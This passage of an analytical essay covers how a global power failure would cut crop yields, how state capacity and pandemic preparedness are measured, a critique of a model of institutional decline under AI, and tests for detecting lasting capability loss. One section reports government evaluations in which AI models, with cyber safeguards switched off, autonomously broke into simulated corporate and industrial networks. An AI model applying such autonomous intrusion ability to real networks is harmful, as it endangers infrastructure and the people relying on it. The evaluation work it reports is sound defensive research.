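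Moersdorf and colleagues describe a food system in which a few hubs, such as the United States, dominate trade and a few very large corporations dominate the industry. Governments can make a shortage worse by banning food exports for fear of running out. Other countries may then do the same, leaving people hungry even though the world has enough food.

### If electricity and industry failed everywhere

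The extreme case is global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which electricity fails around the world, stopping most industry. Moersdorf and colleagues list four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks on many grids, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home. They estimate how such a failure would affect yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein in the human diet.

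The researchers divided the world's farmland into grid cells of five arcminutes, or roughly 9 km across at the equator. For each crop, they fitted a statistical model that relates yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery use, climate and soil. They used 80% of the cells to fit each model and the other 20% to check it. They then changed the inputs to match conditions after the catastrophe and calculated the new yields.

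In the first year, farmers can still draw on stocks. The estimated 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground is more than the 111 million tonnes of oil products farming uses in a year, so tractors keep running. Fertilizer and pesticide factories have stopped, which leaves farmers with only about a tenth of their usual supply, and electric irrigation pumps no longer work. In the second year, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides have run out, so farmers rely on draft cattle and use their manure for nitrogen.

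| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In the second year, yields fall by about 48% in North America and Oceania and 44% in Europe and South America. Some areas, including parts of Central Europe, lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% on average over the two years, with little difference between the first and second, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

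These estimates are probably too optimistic. The model compares places that farm differently today, mostly with data from around 2010, so it treats a German field without tractors much like a field elsewhere that never had them. But the German farmer would have no trained oxen, the wrong tools and no experience of working that way. Moersdorf and colleagues had to leave out farmers' knowledge, seed supply and crop varieties, and they expect most of the omitted factors to make the losses worse. Corn is especially exposed because most farmers buy new hybrid seed from companies that would probably be unable to supply it. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the fall at 60%. At least one of the model's results is also implausible, that rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, so its local results deserve less confidence than the overall pattern.

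The food available to people could fall less than yields, because much of today's corn and soybean crop feeds animals and people could eat it instead. But the study assumes that some transport still works, and global food reserves normally last only four to seven months. It also doesn't estimate how long the power would stay off or how quickly farming would recover, so its results show how deep and widespread a loss could be, but not whether it would last.

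*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports because of lower yields after an infrastructure loss. It concludes that a sudden loss of sunlight, as after a nuclear war, would probably disrupt food trade more. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a case in which all farming and fishing stop but infrastructure is undamaged. A country such as the United States could then rely on its large food reserves while its industry scaled up alternative foods. Many of the ways to survive without farms depend on industry, so losing electricity could make them unavailable as well as reduce harvests.

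### AI attacks on simulated networks

Of the four causes in the crop study, a coordinated cyberattack is the most directly related to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how well they can attack computer networks without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

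AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for a better-protected network with no planted route in.

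| 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

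The count of 12 comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which also reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. This is very rapid progress for eight months, and almost anyone who had a model of this kind without its safeguards could afford such an attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects openly downloadable models to have comparable abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

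Zero Energy simulates a commercial research company, not a power grid. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One important Windows defence was off, and a router configuration mistake let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Haigh warns that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, though he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

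An attacker who has taken over a company's computers would still face several obstacles to causing a lasting global outage. The first is understanding the industrial machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports the security firm Kaspersky's finding that, among the few attacks that reach industrial equipment, the outcome depends mostly on whether the attacker understands the equipment well enough to break it. Cooling Tower is more relevant to this obstacle than the other two ranges, but its seven-step simulation is far simpler than a national grid. The obstacle may be shrinking, since AI could supply some of the missing knowledge.

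Then the attack would have to succeed almost everywhere. If an attacker had a 30% chance against each of 20 independently run grids, the chance of bringing down all 20 on the first try would be 0.3 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 29 billion. In practice an attacker could keep trying, and the grids might share software with the same flaw, which would make the chance much higher. How much higher depends on how concentrated the market for grid software is. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure won't necessarily spread between connected systems, because spare equipment, alternative suppliers and manual procedures can contain it.

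The damage would also have to persist despite repairs. In August, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown. Operators can often restore wiped software from backups, so an outage lasting years would probably require the destruction of equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. However, a grid can stay down for a long time without losing all its equipment. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) mentions an island that had restored less than 20% of its electricity a month after a disaster. After a global failure, no other country could spare crews or parts for repairs.

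AISI's results are good evidence that breaking into networks is becoming easier, and they make the early stages of a catastrophic attack more plausible. They provide almost no evidence about how long an outage would last. A withdrawal test, in which operators restart part of the grid without its normal software, would provide more.

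## Institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is the ability to make decisions, carry them out, enforce them, and correct them. Repairing a power grid takes institutions with this capacity as well as engineers. For example, a regulator that wants every grid company to keep spare transformers has to settle on a number, inspect the warehouses, fine companies that cheat, and raise the number if it turns out to be too low.

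A government can do all this without being democratic or good. A dictatorship may collect taxes efficiently and spend them on secret police, while a freely elected government struggles to deliver the mail. Democracy may well help governments correct mistakes, because voters, courts and journalists tell officials about problems that subordinates would rather hide. But researchers can test this only if their measure of capacity doesn't already include whether a government holds elections.

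### Estimating state capacity

Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity as the ability to perform a modern state's core functions: protecting the country from external threats, keeping order, running the administration and infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. They deliberately leave out how rulers reach decisions, so their measure covers carrying out and enforcing decisions better than making and correcting them.

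They also try to separate what a state can do from what it chooses to do. A low tax take may mean that officials can't collect more, or that voters don't want them to. So Hanson and Sigman also look at the mix of taxes. An income tax requires records on millions of people, whereas customs duties mainly require officers at the ports, so heavy reliance on customs duties suggests a weak state. This is one of 21 indicators, which fall roughly into three groups:

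- **Extraction:** for example, tax revenue as a share of GDP.
- **Coercion:** military spending per person, and how much of its territory the government controls.
- **Administration:** how often the country holds a census, and experts' ratings of its civil service.

Nobody can observe capacity directly, so they treat it as a hidden quantity that influences all the indicators. For indicator $k$ in country $i$ and year $t$, their model is

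$$x_{kit} = c_k + \lambda_k\, y_{it} + \varepsilon_{ki}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the country's capacity, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, $c_k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{ki}$ is error. A teacher could estimate pupils' general ability in the same way from 21 exams of varying reliability, even if most pupils had sat only about half of them. The estimates cover 1960 to 2015.

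Hanson and Sigman check their capacity scores against an earlier experiment in which researchers posted ten letters to undeliverable addresses in each of 159 countries and waited for the post office to return them. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. Allowing for income per person, a country one point higher on the capacity scale (roughly one standard deviation) returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters, and did so 69 days sooner. Another check uses people's habit of rounding their age to a multiple of five when they have little reason to know it exactly. This rounding is rarer in high-capacity states, presumably because their officials ask for dates of birth more often. The scores also show large declines between 1975 and 2015, with the biggest in Somalia, Libya, Venezuela, Syria, Kuwait and Iraq.

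Hanson and Sigman tried to estimate extraction, coercion and administration separately, but the calculation did not settle on stable values. They conclude that the three are closely intertwined in practice. A single score is therefore reasonable for comparing countries, but it could hide a change caused by AI if, for example, tax collection improved while judges lost the ability to weigh evidence.

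The model also assumes that each indicator's relationship to capacity never changes, and AI could make that assumption false. The World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system is the indicator most closely correlated with the overall score, at 0.83. If AI compiled the statistics, the rating could rise while the number of officials able to compile them fell. The published series still ends in 2015, according to QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a page in a Swedish university's data catalogue, so it can't yet show whether anything like this has happened.

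### The World Bank's governance indicators

The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are more current and better known. The World Bank combines ratings from businesses, households and experts into six scores, including government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption.

The main criticism is that these ratings record perceptions. An analyst who sees a booming economy may assume that the civil service must be good, and a ministry can keep its reputation for years after its best people have left. Hanson and Sigman mention a similar concern about a commercial rating of bureaucratic quality that they use. They note that critics also object to how the WGI combine their sources and to the blurred boundaries between the six scores. Defenders can answer that perceptions sometimes capture what official records miss. For example, importers know whether customs officers take bribes,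 which can't be learned from the statutes.

Hanson and Sigman's estimates correlate at 0.91 with the WGI score for government effectiveness, but part of the agreement is automatic because the two measures draw on some of the same ratings. The returned letters are better evidence, although they test only one service.

AI makes perceptions harder to interpret. If an agency used AI to answer applications in a day instead of a month, the public would rightly think that its service had improved, but could not tell whether any of its staff could still decide a difficult case. The World Bank has also traditionally rescaled the scores each year so that the world average is zero. Like the economic complexity index, these rescaled scores can't show a decline that affects every country equally.

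### COVID-19 as a test of preparedness scores

Governments rarely face the same emergency at the same time, so there are few chances to check whether a high score on a capacity index predicts good performance. COVID-19 tested the Global Health Security Index within months of its publication in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand tied for 35th with 54.

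Early results looked very bad for the index. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand did best, the United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. Countries the index rated higher tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* also found a weak correlation (0.31) between higher ratings and more deaths per million up to July 2020.

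These comparisons had serious problems. Recoveries made up a quarter of the ranking by Abbey and colleagues, whose data gave the United Kingdom a recovery rate of 0.45% and New Zealand one of 124%. Such figures reflect record-keeping rather than patient outcomes. The comparisons also covered only the first few months of the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55. One plausible reason for the early correlation is that the virus happened to reach some well-prepared countries first.

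The number of deaths a country reports depends partly on its institutional capacity. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported COVID-19 deaths with modelled estimates of the true number. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their estimated deaths, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A country with weak institutions could therefore appear to have had few deaths because many went unrecorded.

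Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age. For 183 countries, they used estimates of excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

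$$\text{ratio}_c = \frac{\text{excess deaths}_c}{\sum_i u_i\, p_{ic}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group $i$, and $p_{ic}$ is the number of people of that age in country $c$. Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 10,000 excess deaths, and the reference death rate is 1 in 10,000 below age 65 and 1 in 100 above it. A country with 2 million older people would have 20,800 expected deaths, so its ratio is 0.48. A country with only 300,000 older people would have 3,970, so its ratio is 2.52. The younger country did about five times worse, even though both have the same crude death rate.

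Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have fewer excess deaths. The association persisted after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for income per person. But it didn't appear when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. The result therefore depends on which model of uncounted deaths is right. The index's makers also had a stake in the result, and the GHS Index website lists researchers from NTI, one of those makers, among those who did the study.

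The parts of the index that best predicted deaths had little to do with pandemics. The rating of general government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, stronger than that of the whole index. The correlations for laboratory systems (−0.14), response-plan exercises (−0.12) and the epidemiology workforce (−0.11) were much weaker and not statistically significant.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weaker within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies. They suggest that the index mainly indicates a country's broader structural capacity. A real effect is also harder to detect in smaller groups, however, so the index might still reflect some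 differences between similar countries.

Studies still disagree about how much adjusting for age matters. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that it barely changed the ranking of a selection of countries. The adjustment probably matters most when a comparison mixes old populations with very young ones, as the 183-country study did.

The index probably measures something real, although the early critics were right that nobody could use it to forecast which rich country would cope best. Laboratories and written plans help only if leaders use them and people cooperate. The dispute also shows a danger in using recorded failures to measure institutions. When institutions weaken, officials may find fewer of their own failures, so the record can improve.

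### A simulation of decline under AI

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how fast AI might erode institutions. The paper builds on the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Its scenario is set after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In its scenario, AI systems that compete for attention push dramatic crises to the top of the agenda, so governments move money and staff from prevention to emergencies. Analysts who could have spotted slower dangers leave. Officials then delegate more to AI, get less practice, and become less able to challenge its recommendations.

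The core of the model is one equation for $C$, people's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

$D_t$ is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. $U_t$ is 1 in a year when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% a year and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%, so capacity can fall by at most 17% a year.

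Sahoo argues that the decline becomes irreversible below some threshold, because rebuilding expertise would look like a worse investment than buying more AI. Sahoo reports that institutions reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as a register where people can challenge AI decisions. A chart caption in the same paper gives 18 and 25 years, each with a margin of three or four. Neither of the paper's two equations has a term for safeguards, so readers can't reproduce the safeguards' reported effect.

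Sahoo also doesn't give a number for the threshold, although the result depends heavily on it. The table shows how long capacity would take to fall to three possible thresholds if officials delegated every decision and never used their own judgement. The last column gives Sahoo's results for the same loss rates.

| Loss rates (δ, α) | Years to fall to a half | Years to fall to a fifth | Years to fall to a twentieth | Sahoo's result without safeguards |
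|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 2% | 14 | 31 | 58 | 40–50 years |
| 8%, 9% | 4 | 9 | 16 | 15–20 years |
| 15%, 15% | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8–12 years |

Sahoo acknowledges that the timing varies from 8 to 50 years but treats the existence of the threshold as a robust finding because institutions reach it in every scenario. The equation guarantees this result because it has no term for training or hiring. Capacity can only fall or stay constant, and under continued delegation it eventually falls below any threshold above zero. If training added 5% of the original capacity each year, capacity would level off at about 29% of its starting value, even at the full 17% rate of loss. If training added 10%, it would level off at about 59%. Governments might refuse to pay for that training, as Sahoo expects, but then the irreversibility comes from an assumption about budgets, not from the simulation.

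The evidence for the loss rates is also weak. Sahoo draws partly on studies that, according to the paper, found losses of 10% to 15% a month in people's ability to correct an AI's decisions, but then gives 10% to 15% as the yearly rate. A 10% monthly loss compounds to 72% a year, and a 15% loss to 86%. For disuse, Sahoo cites monthly losses of 5% to 20% and says that they scale to 8% to 12% a year. A few lines later, Sahoo converts 10% to 20% a month into 60% to 95% a year and calls the chosen 9% conservative. The monthly figures can't support a rate of 9% unless they apply to institutions, and if they do, a ministry could lose most of its competence within a year, which seems implausible.

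Removing the monthly studies leaves several yearly rates of roughly 5% to 15%, which at least includes the 8% and 9% in the model. But some of the citations look doubtful. Sahoo cites a book for a yearly loss of about 8% during the privatisation of British prisons, but the reference list dates the book to 1989, and Britain's first modern privately run prison opened in 1992. The source for one of the monthly rates of skill loss is an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. These rates need checking against the original works before anyone uses them.

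Sahoo's only historical test uses the US federal budget. By the paper's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages presumably refer only to the programmes Sahoo classified. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they measure spending, not competence, and most of the period came before officials could have delegated much to modern AI. The simulation is therefore a way of setting out an argument, not evidence that AI has weakened any institution.

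### Looking for the effect of AI

Direct evidence would come from comparing the same court, agency or legislature before and after it adopted AI, preferably with a withdrawal test. Hanson and Sigman's estimates stop too early for this, the health-security studies don't examine AI use, and Sahoo's budget figures don't measure competence, so none of them shows whether AI has made any public institution better or worse at its job. The experiments on doctors and programmers make some loss of skill plausible, but an institution can compensate for individuals' mistakes. For example, when a lawyer relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented, the opposing lawyers and the judge caught the error.

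Sahoo proposes some useful measures, including how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs and how often people challenge an AI's recommendations. Job tenure is easy to track, and a fall would be an early warning, much like the shrinking number of people who knew how to make Fogbank. Fewer challenges could mean either that officials have stopped checking or that the AI makes fewer mistakes. To find out which, an agency could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases again without AI.

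Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the 5,000 errors and leave 2,000 uncorrected. The office then adopts AI, which cuts the error rate to 3%, but the reviewers come to trust it and catch only 20% of the 3,000 errors. Recorded corrections fall from 3,000 to 600, which looks like a great improvement, but the number of people left with a wrong decision rises from 2,000 to 2,400.

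## How a sustained decline would be detected

To judge from the indicators whether capability has been lost, someone has to choose a baseline, how to combine the evidence from science, the economy and institutions, and how far capability must fall, and for how long, before the fall counts as a loss. Each choice can reverse the conclusion, so it is best to make them before a decline starts, when nobody yet knows which choice would suit them.

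### Choosing a baseline

Suppose AI raises world output tenfold over 20 years, and output then halves over the next ten. Output would end up at five times today's level but half its peak, so whether that is a decline depends on which of the two is the baseline.

| Baseline | Value | How output of 500 compares |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date (today) | 100 | Five times as high |
| Past peak | 1,000 | 50% lower |
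| Trend before AI (2% growth for 30 years) | 181 | Nearly three times as high |
| Trend during the boom, continued for ten more years | 3,162 | 84% lower |

Comparing current capability with that of a fixed date shows whether people can do more now than they could then, while a past peak can be used as the baseline to measure how much they have lost since. A trend is the most speculative baseline because it assumes growth would have continued.

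The past peak is usually the best baseline for detecting a loss. If output grew to five times today's level and then halved, the fall could do great harm even though output would still be above today's, because by then the world might have more people, and water systems and hospitals that only the larger economy could maintain. A single peak year may be a fluke, so the average of the best five years is safer.

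For unaided capability, the past peak is useful only if testing began before people adopted AI. In the earlier example, the number of studies the grid engineers could complete in a year without AI fell from 10,000 to 3,600. If their companies had only begun testing in the tenth year, they would have recorded 3,600 as the past peak and never detected the loss.

A moving baseline can hide a slow decline. If an agency compares each year with the average of the previous five, a capability that shrinks by 3% a year always looks about 9% below normal, even after 25 years, when it has lost more than half its original level. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technologies, so a baseline should specify functions, such as delivering a certain amount of electricity, rather than the number of power companies.

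### Combining the domains

Suppose a country's economic capacity is at 0.9 of its baseline, its institutional capacity at 0.8 and its scientific capacity at 0.3. Three common rules for combining these scores give different results:

$$\frac{0.9+0.8+0.3}{3} = 0.67, \qquad \sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.60, \qquad \min(0.9,\,0.8,\,0.3) = 0.30$$

The arithmetic mean is right when strength in one area can fully make up for weakness in another. Gas and solar plants both supply electricity, so it makes sense to add their output. The minimum is right when every part is essential. A hospital with surgeons and operating theatres but no anaesthetics can't do most operations, however many surgeons it hires.

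The geometric mean suits cases in between, where the domains support one another but can partly compensate. Halving any one of three scores lowers the index by about 21%, and a score of zero brings it to zero. Over a few years, this is probably the best description of science, the economy and institutions. Over several decades, the minimum may be more accurate, because an economy that can't train scientists will eventually struggle to maintain its technology.

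Even the geometric mean could hide a decline during an AI boom. If economic output rises to ten times its baseline while institutions stay at 0.8 and science at 0.3, the arithmetic mean is 3.7 and the geometric mean is 1.34, so both indicate a gain. Capping each score at 1 lowers the geometric mean to 0.62. The cap discards real progress above the baseline, which an index designed to detect losses doesn't need to record.

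The minimum magnifies measurement error, which is a different weakness. Suppose 20 indicators all have a true score of 0.8, but each measurement is typically off by 0.1. The lowest of the 20 measurements will average about 0.61, which looks like a serious loss even though nothing has changed. It's therefore better to publish the separate scores alongside any composite index and to remeasure the lowest score before acting on it.

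### What Seshat shows about a single score

The choice of rule would matter much less if the domains usually rose and fell together. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Seshat, a historical and archaeological database of past societies. Turchin, Currie and colleagues used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018) to compare societies in 30 places over up to 10,000 years. They recorded 51 variables and grouped them into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing and money.

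All nine characteristics were correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. Turchin and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables that captures the most variation. One combination accounted for 77.2% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the nine characteristics had been unrelated. The researchers also predicted each characteristic of the societies in one world region from patterns in the others. This worked well in regions with plenty of data, but poorly in some with only a few societies.

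This is good evidence that large societies tend to have writing, officials and money, while small ones tend not to, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a society declines. Height and weight are strongly correlated among people of all ages, but someone who falls ill may lose a lot of weight without getting shorter. Turchin and colleagues give a similar example from Italy, which kept its writing, texts and coins after the fall of Rome while the scale of its political organisation shrank.

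The sampling also makes declines hard to study. Turchin and colleagues took one observation per century and left out any polity (an independent political unit) that formed and ended between observations. A collapse can be missing from the data if another large society immediately takes over the territory. The researchers say that studying collapse will require more data and different methods. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that complexity falls less often than it rises, so there are also fewer cases to study.

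Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, argue that a single dimension can capture most of the variation and still miss the most interesting part. In their example, a straight line through points along a regular wave accounts for 98% of the variation but doesn't show the wave. In the Seshat data, they found that societies tended first to grow in size, then to improve their writing, record-keeping and money, and then to grow again. They suggest that a society may become unstable if its ability to process information lags behind its size, though they consider the database too small to test this. If they are right, a widening gap between domains could be a warning that a single score would hide.

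Turchin and colleagues found that societies fall along a scale, but other researchers have found distinct groups. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 past societies into two broad types with five subgroups. Shin and colleagues also found two clusters in the original data, but concluded that they were probably a statistical artefact, partly because societies enter the database at different stages of development. These disputes are hard to settle with independent evidence. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six use Seshat.

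None of this is a reason to assume that science, industry and government would decline together in the 21st century, especially if AI kept one of them running while people lost their skills in another.

### Depth, duration and false alarms

A rule for detecting sustained loss needs both a depth and a duration, for example capability at least 25% below the baseline for at least ten years. These shouldn't be merged into one number, because a year at half capacity and ten years at 95% produce the same total shortfall but require very different responses. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapses, also uses separate numbers for how much survives a collapse and how long recovery is delayed.

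A ten-year rule can't confirm a loss until ten years have passed. Officials therefore also need a test that detects a downward shift early, even though it can't show whether the shift will last. One option is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. It adds up small shortfalls that would each look like bad luck. If $x_t$ is this year's value and $\mu$ the normal level, the running total is

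$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu - k - x_t)$$

The allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from accumulating in the total. The total never goes below zero, so good years can't hide a later fall. The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

Suppose an index of repair capacity normally averages 100, with a standard deviation of 2. We set $k$ at 1, so any value below 99 adds to the total. In year 5 the index shifts to a lower average.

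| Year | Index | 99 minus index | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 102 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 97 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 98 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 99 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 96 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 97 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 96 | 3 | 11 |

The alarm comes in year 8 with a threshold of 5 and in year 10 with a threshold of 8. A rule that required a single year below 95 would still not have triggered an alarm.

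The lower threshold is faster but gives more false alarms. The standard approximation for independent, bell-shaped data gives these averages:

| Threshold | Years between false alarms | Years to detect a fall of 2 points | Years to detect a fall of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 5 | 1–2 |
| 8 | 340 | 8 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, a single indicator gives one false alarm in 69 years, so an agency tracking 50 indicators would get one about every 17 months if they vary independently. With the higher threshold, it would get one about every seven years. Real indicators would probably give more false alarms, because a bad year often leads to another. Monthly data can shorten the delay in detection, and an agency can follow up each alarm with a more expensive check, such as a withdrawal test.

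Even a confirmed ten-year fall doesn't show that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that missing a recovery date is not enough, and that claiming permanence requires evidence about why recovery would remain impossible. One could look for causes that will outlast the fall, such as closed training programmes or retired experts with no successors.

### Early warning from slow recovery

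CUSUM can detect a decline only after it has begun. Critical slowing down might give a warning beforehand. Some systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, in the way that a person who is becoming frail takes longer to get over each cold. In the simplest model, next year's distance from normal is

$$x_{t+1} = \phi\, x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$ and $\phi$ is the share of this year's deviation that remains a year later. This share is also the autocorrelation, or how closely each year resembles the one before. The variance of $x$ is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$. If $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, half of a disturbance takes between six and seven years to fade instead of one, and the variance roughly quadruples. Autocorrelation and variance that rise together are therefore the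 usual warning signs.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues looked for these signs in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021). Pueblo farmers in what is now the US Southwest went through several upheavals between about 500 and 1300 CE, in which many people abandoned their settlements and adopted new ways of living. Tree rings in surviving timber can show the exact year someone cut down a tree, so archaeologists have a yearly record of building activity. Scheffer and colleagues found signs of critical slowing down in this record before repeated transformations. They note that this fits archaeological evidence of increasing violence, and sometimes increasing wealth inequality, in the lead-up to the transformations. Droughts may have triggered the upheavals, but Pueblo societies seem to have become more fragile beforehand.

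This study is one of the best tests of the idea on human societies, partly because so few societies left yearly records. But the upheavals all happened in one region, and the researchers knew their dates. A forecaster would also need to know how often the same signs appear without an upheaval. Long records are essential too. With 30 yearly observations, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so modern yearly statistics might take decades to show a clear rise in autocorrelation. Daily data on power cuts or delayed payments would be more useful.

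A sudden shock from outside comes without such warning. A coordinated cyberattack could bring down a grid that had recovered quickly from every storm, because the attack wouldn't depend on a gradual loss of resilience. The warning signs can also be false, since variance also rises if disturbances get bigger, for example because storms become more severe.

AI could even reverse the signal. If an AI system restores power after small faults faster than people could, disturbances fade more quickly and the grid looks more resilient, even though its operators may be losing the ability to restore power themselves. To detect this loss, a grid company would have to track how quickly its staff recover from faults when the AI is unavailable. Brief AI outages would provide some of this evidence without a planned test.

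### The Human Development Index after 2019

The COVID-19 pandemic is a test of whether these rules can identify a temporary fall. The Human Development Index (HDI), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), combines life expectancy, education and income per person on a scale from 0 to 1. Since 2010 it has been the geometric mean of the scores in these three areas, so a high score in one doesn't fully make up for a low score in another.

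UNDP's 2021/22 report put the world Human Development Index (HDI) at 0.739 in 2019, 0.735 in 2020 and 0.732 in 2021. The index had never before fallen two years in a row, and more than 90% of countries saw a decline in at least one of the two years. Almost any test for a downward shift would have correctly raised an alarm. But the total fall was less than 1%, and the next report put the HDI back at 0.739 in 2022. A rule that required a 25% fall lasting ten years would have correctly found no sustained loss.

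Measured against its earlier trend, the HDI had not fully recovered by 2022. It had risen by an average of almost 0.005 a year since 1990, so without the pandemic it might have reached about 0.753 by then. The world average also hid differences between countries. UNDP reported that all OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, had passed their 2019 level, while 18 of the 35 least developed countries whose HDI had fallen were still below theirs.

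The HDI also detects some kinds of capability loss poorly. Its education component counts the years of schooling adults have completed and children can expect, so it barely changes when schools close for months or pupils learn less. If students everywhere used AI to pass their courses without learning much, the HDI might not change at all.

### Russia after 1991

Russia is a test of whether the rules can detect a real and lasting decline. The table gives approximate figures, mainly from Russian official statistics. So that the figures can be combined, each is divided by its 1990 value and the result is capped at 1.

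| Year | Output (1990 = 1) | Life expectancy (years) | Researchers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
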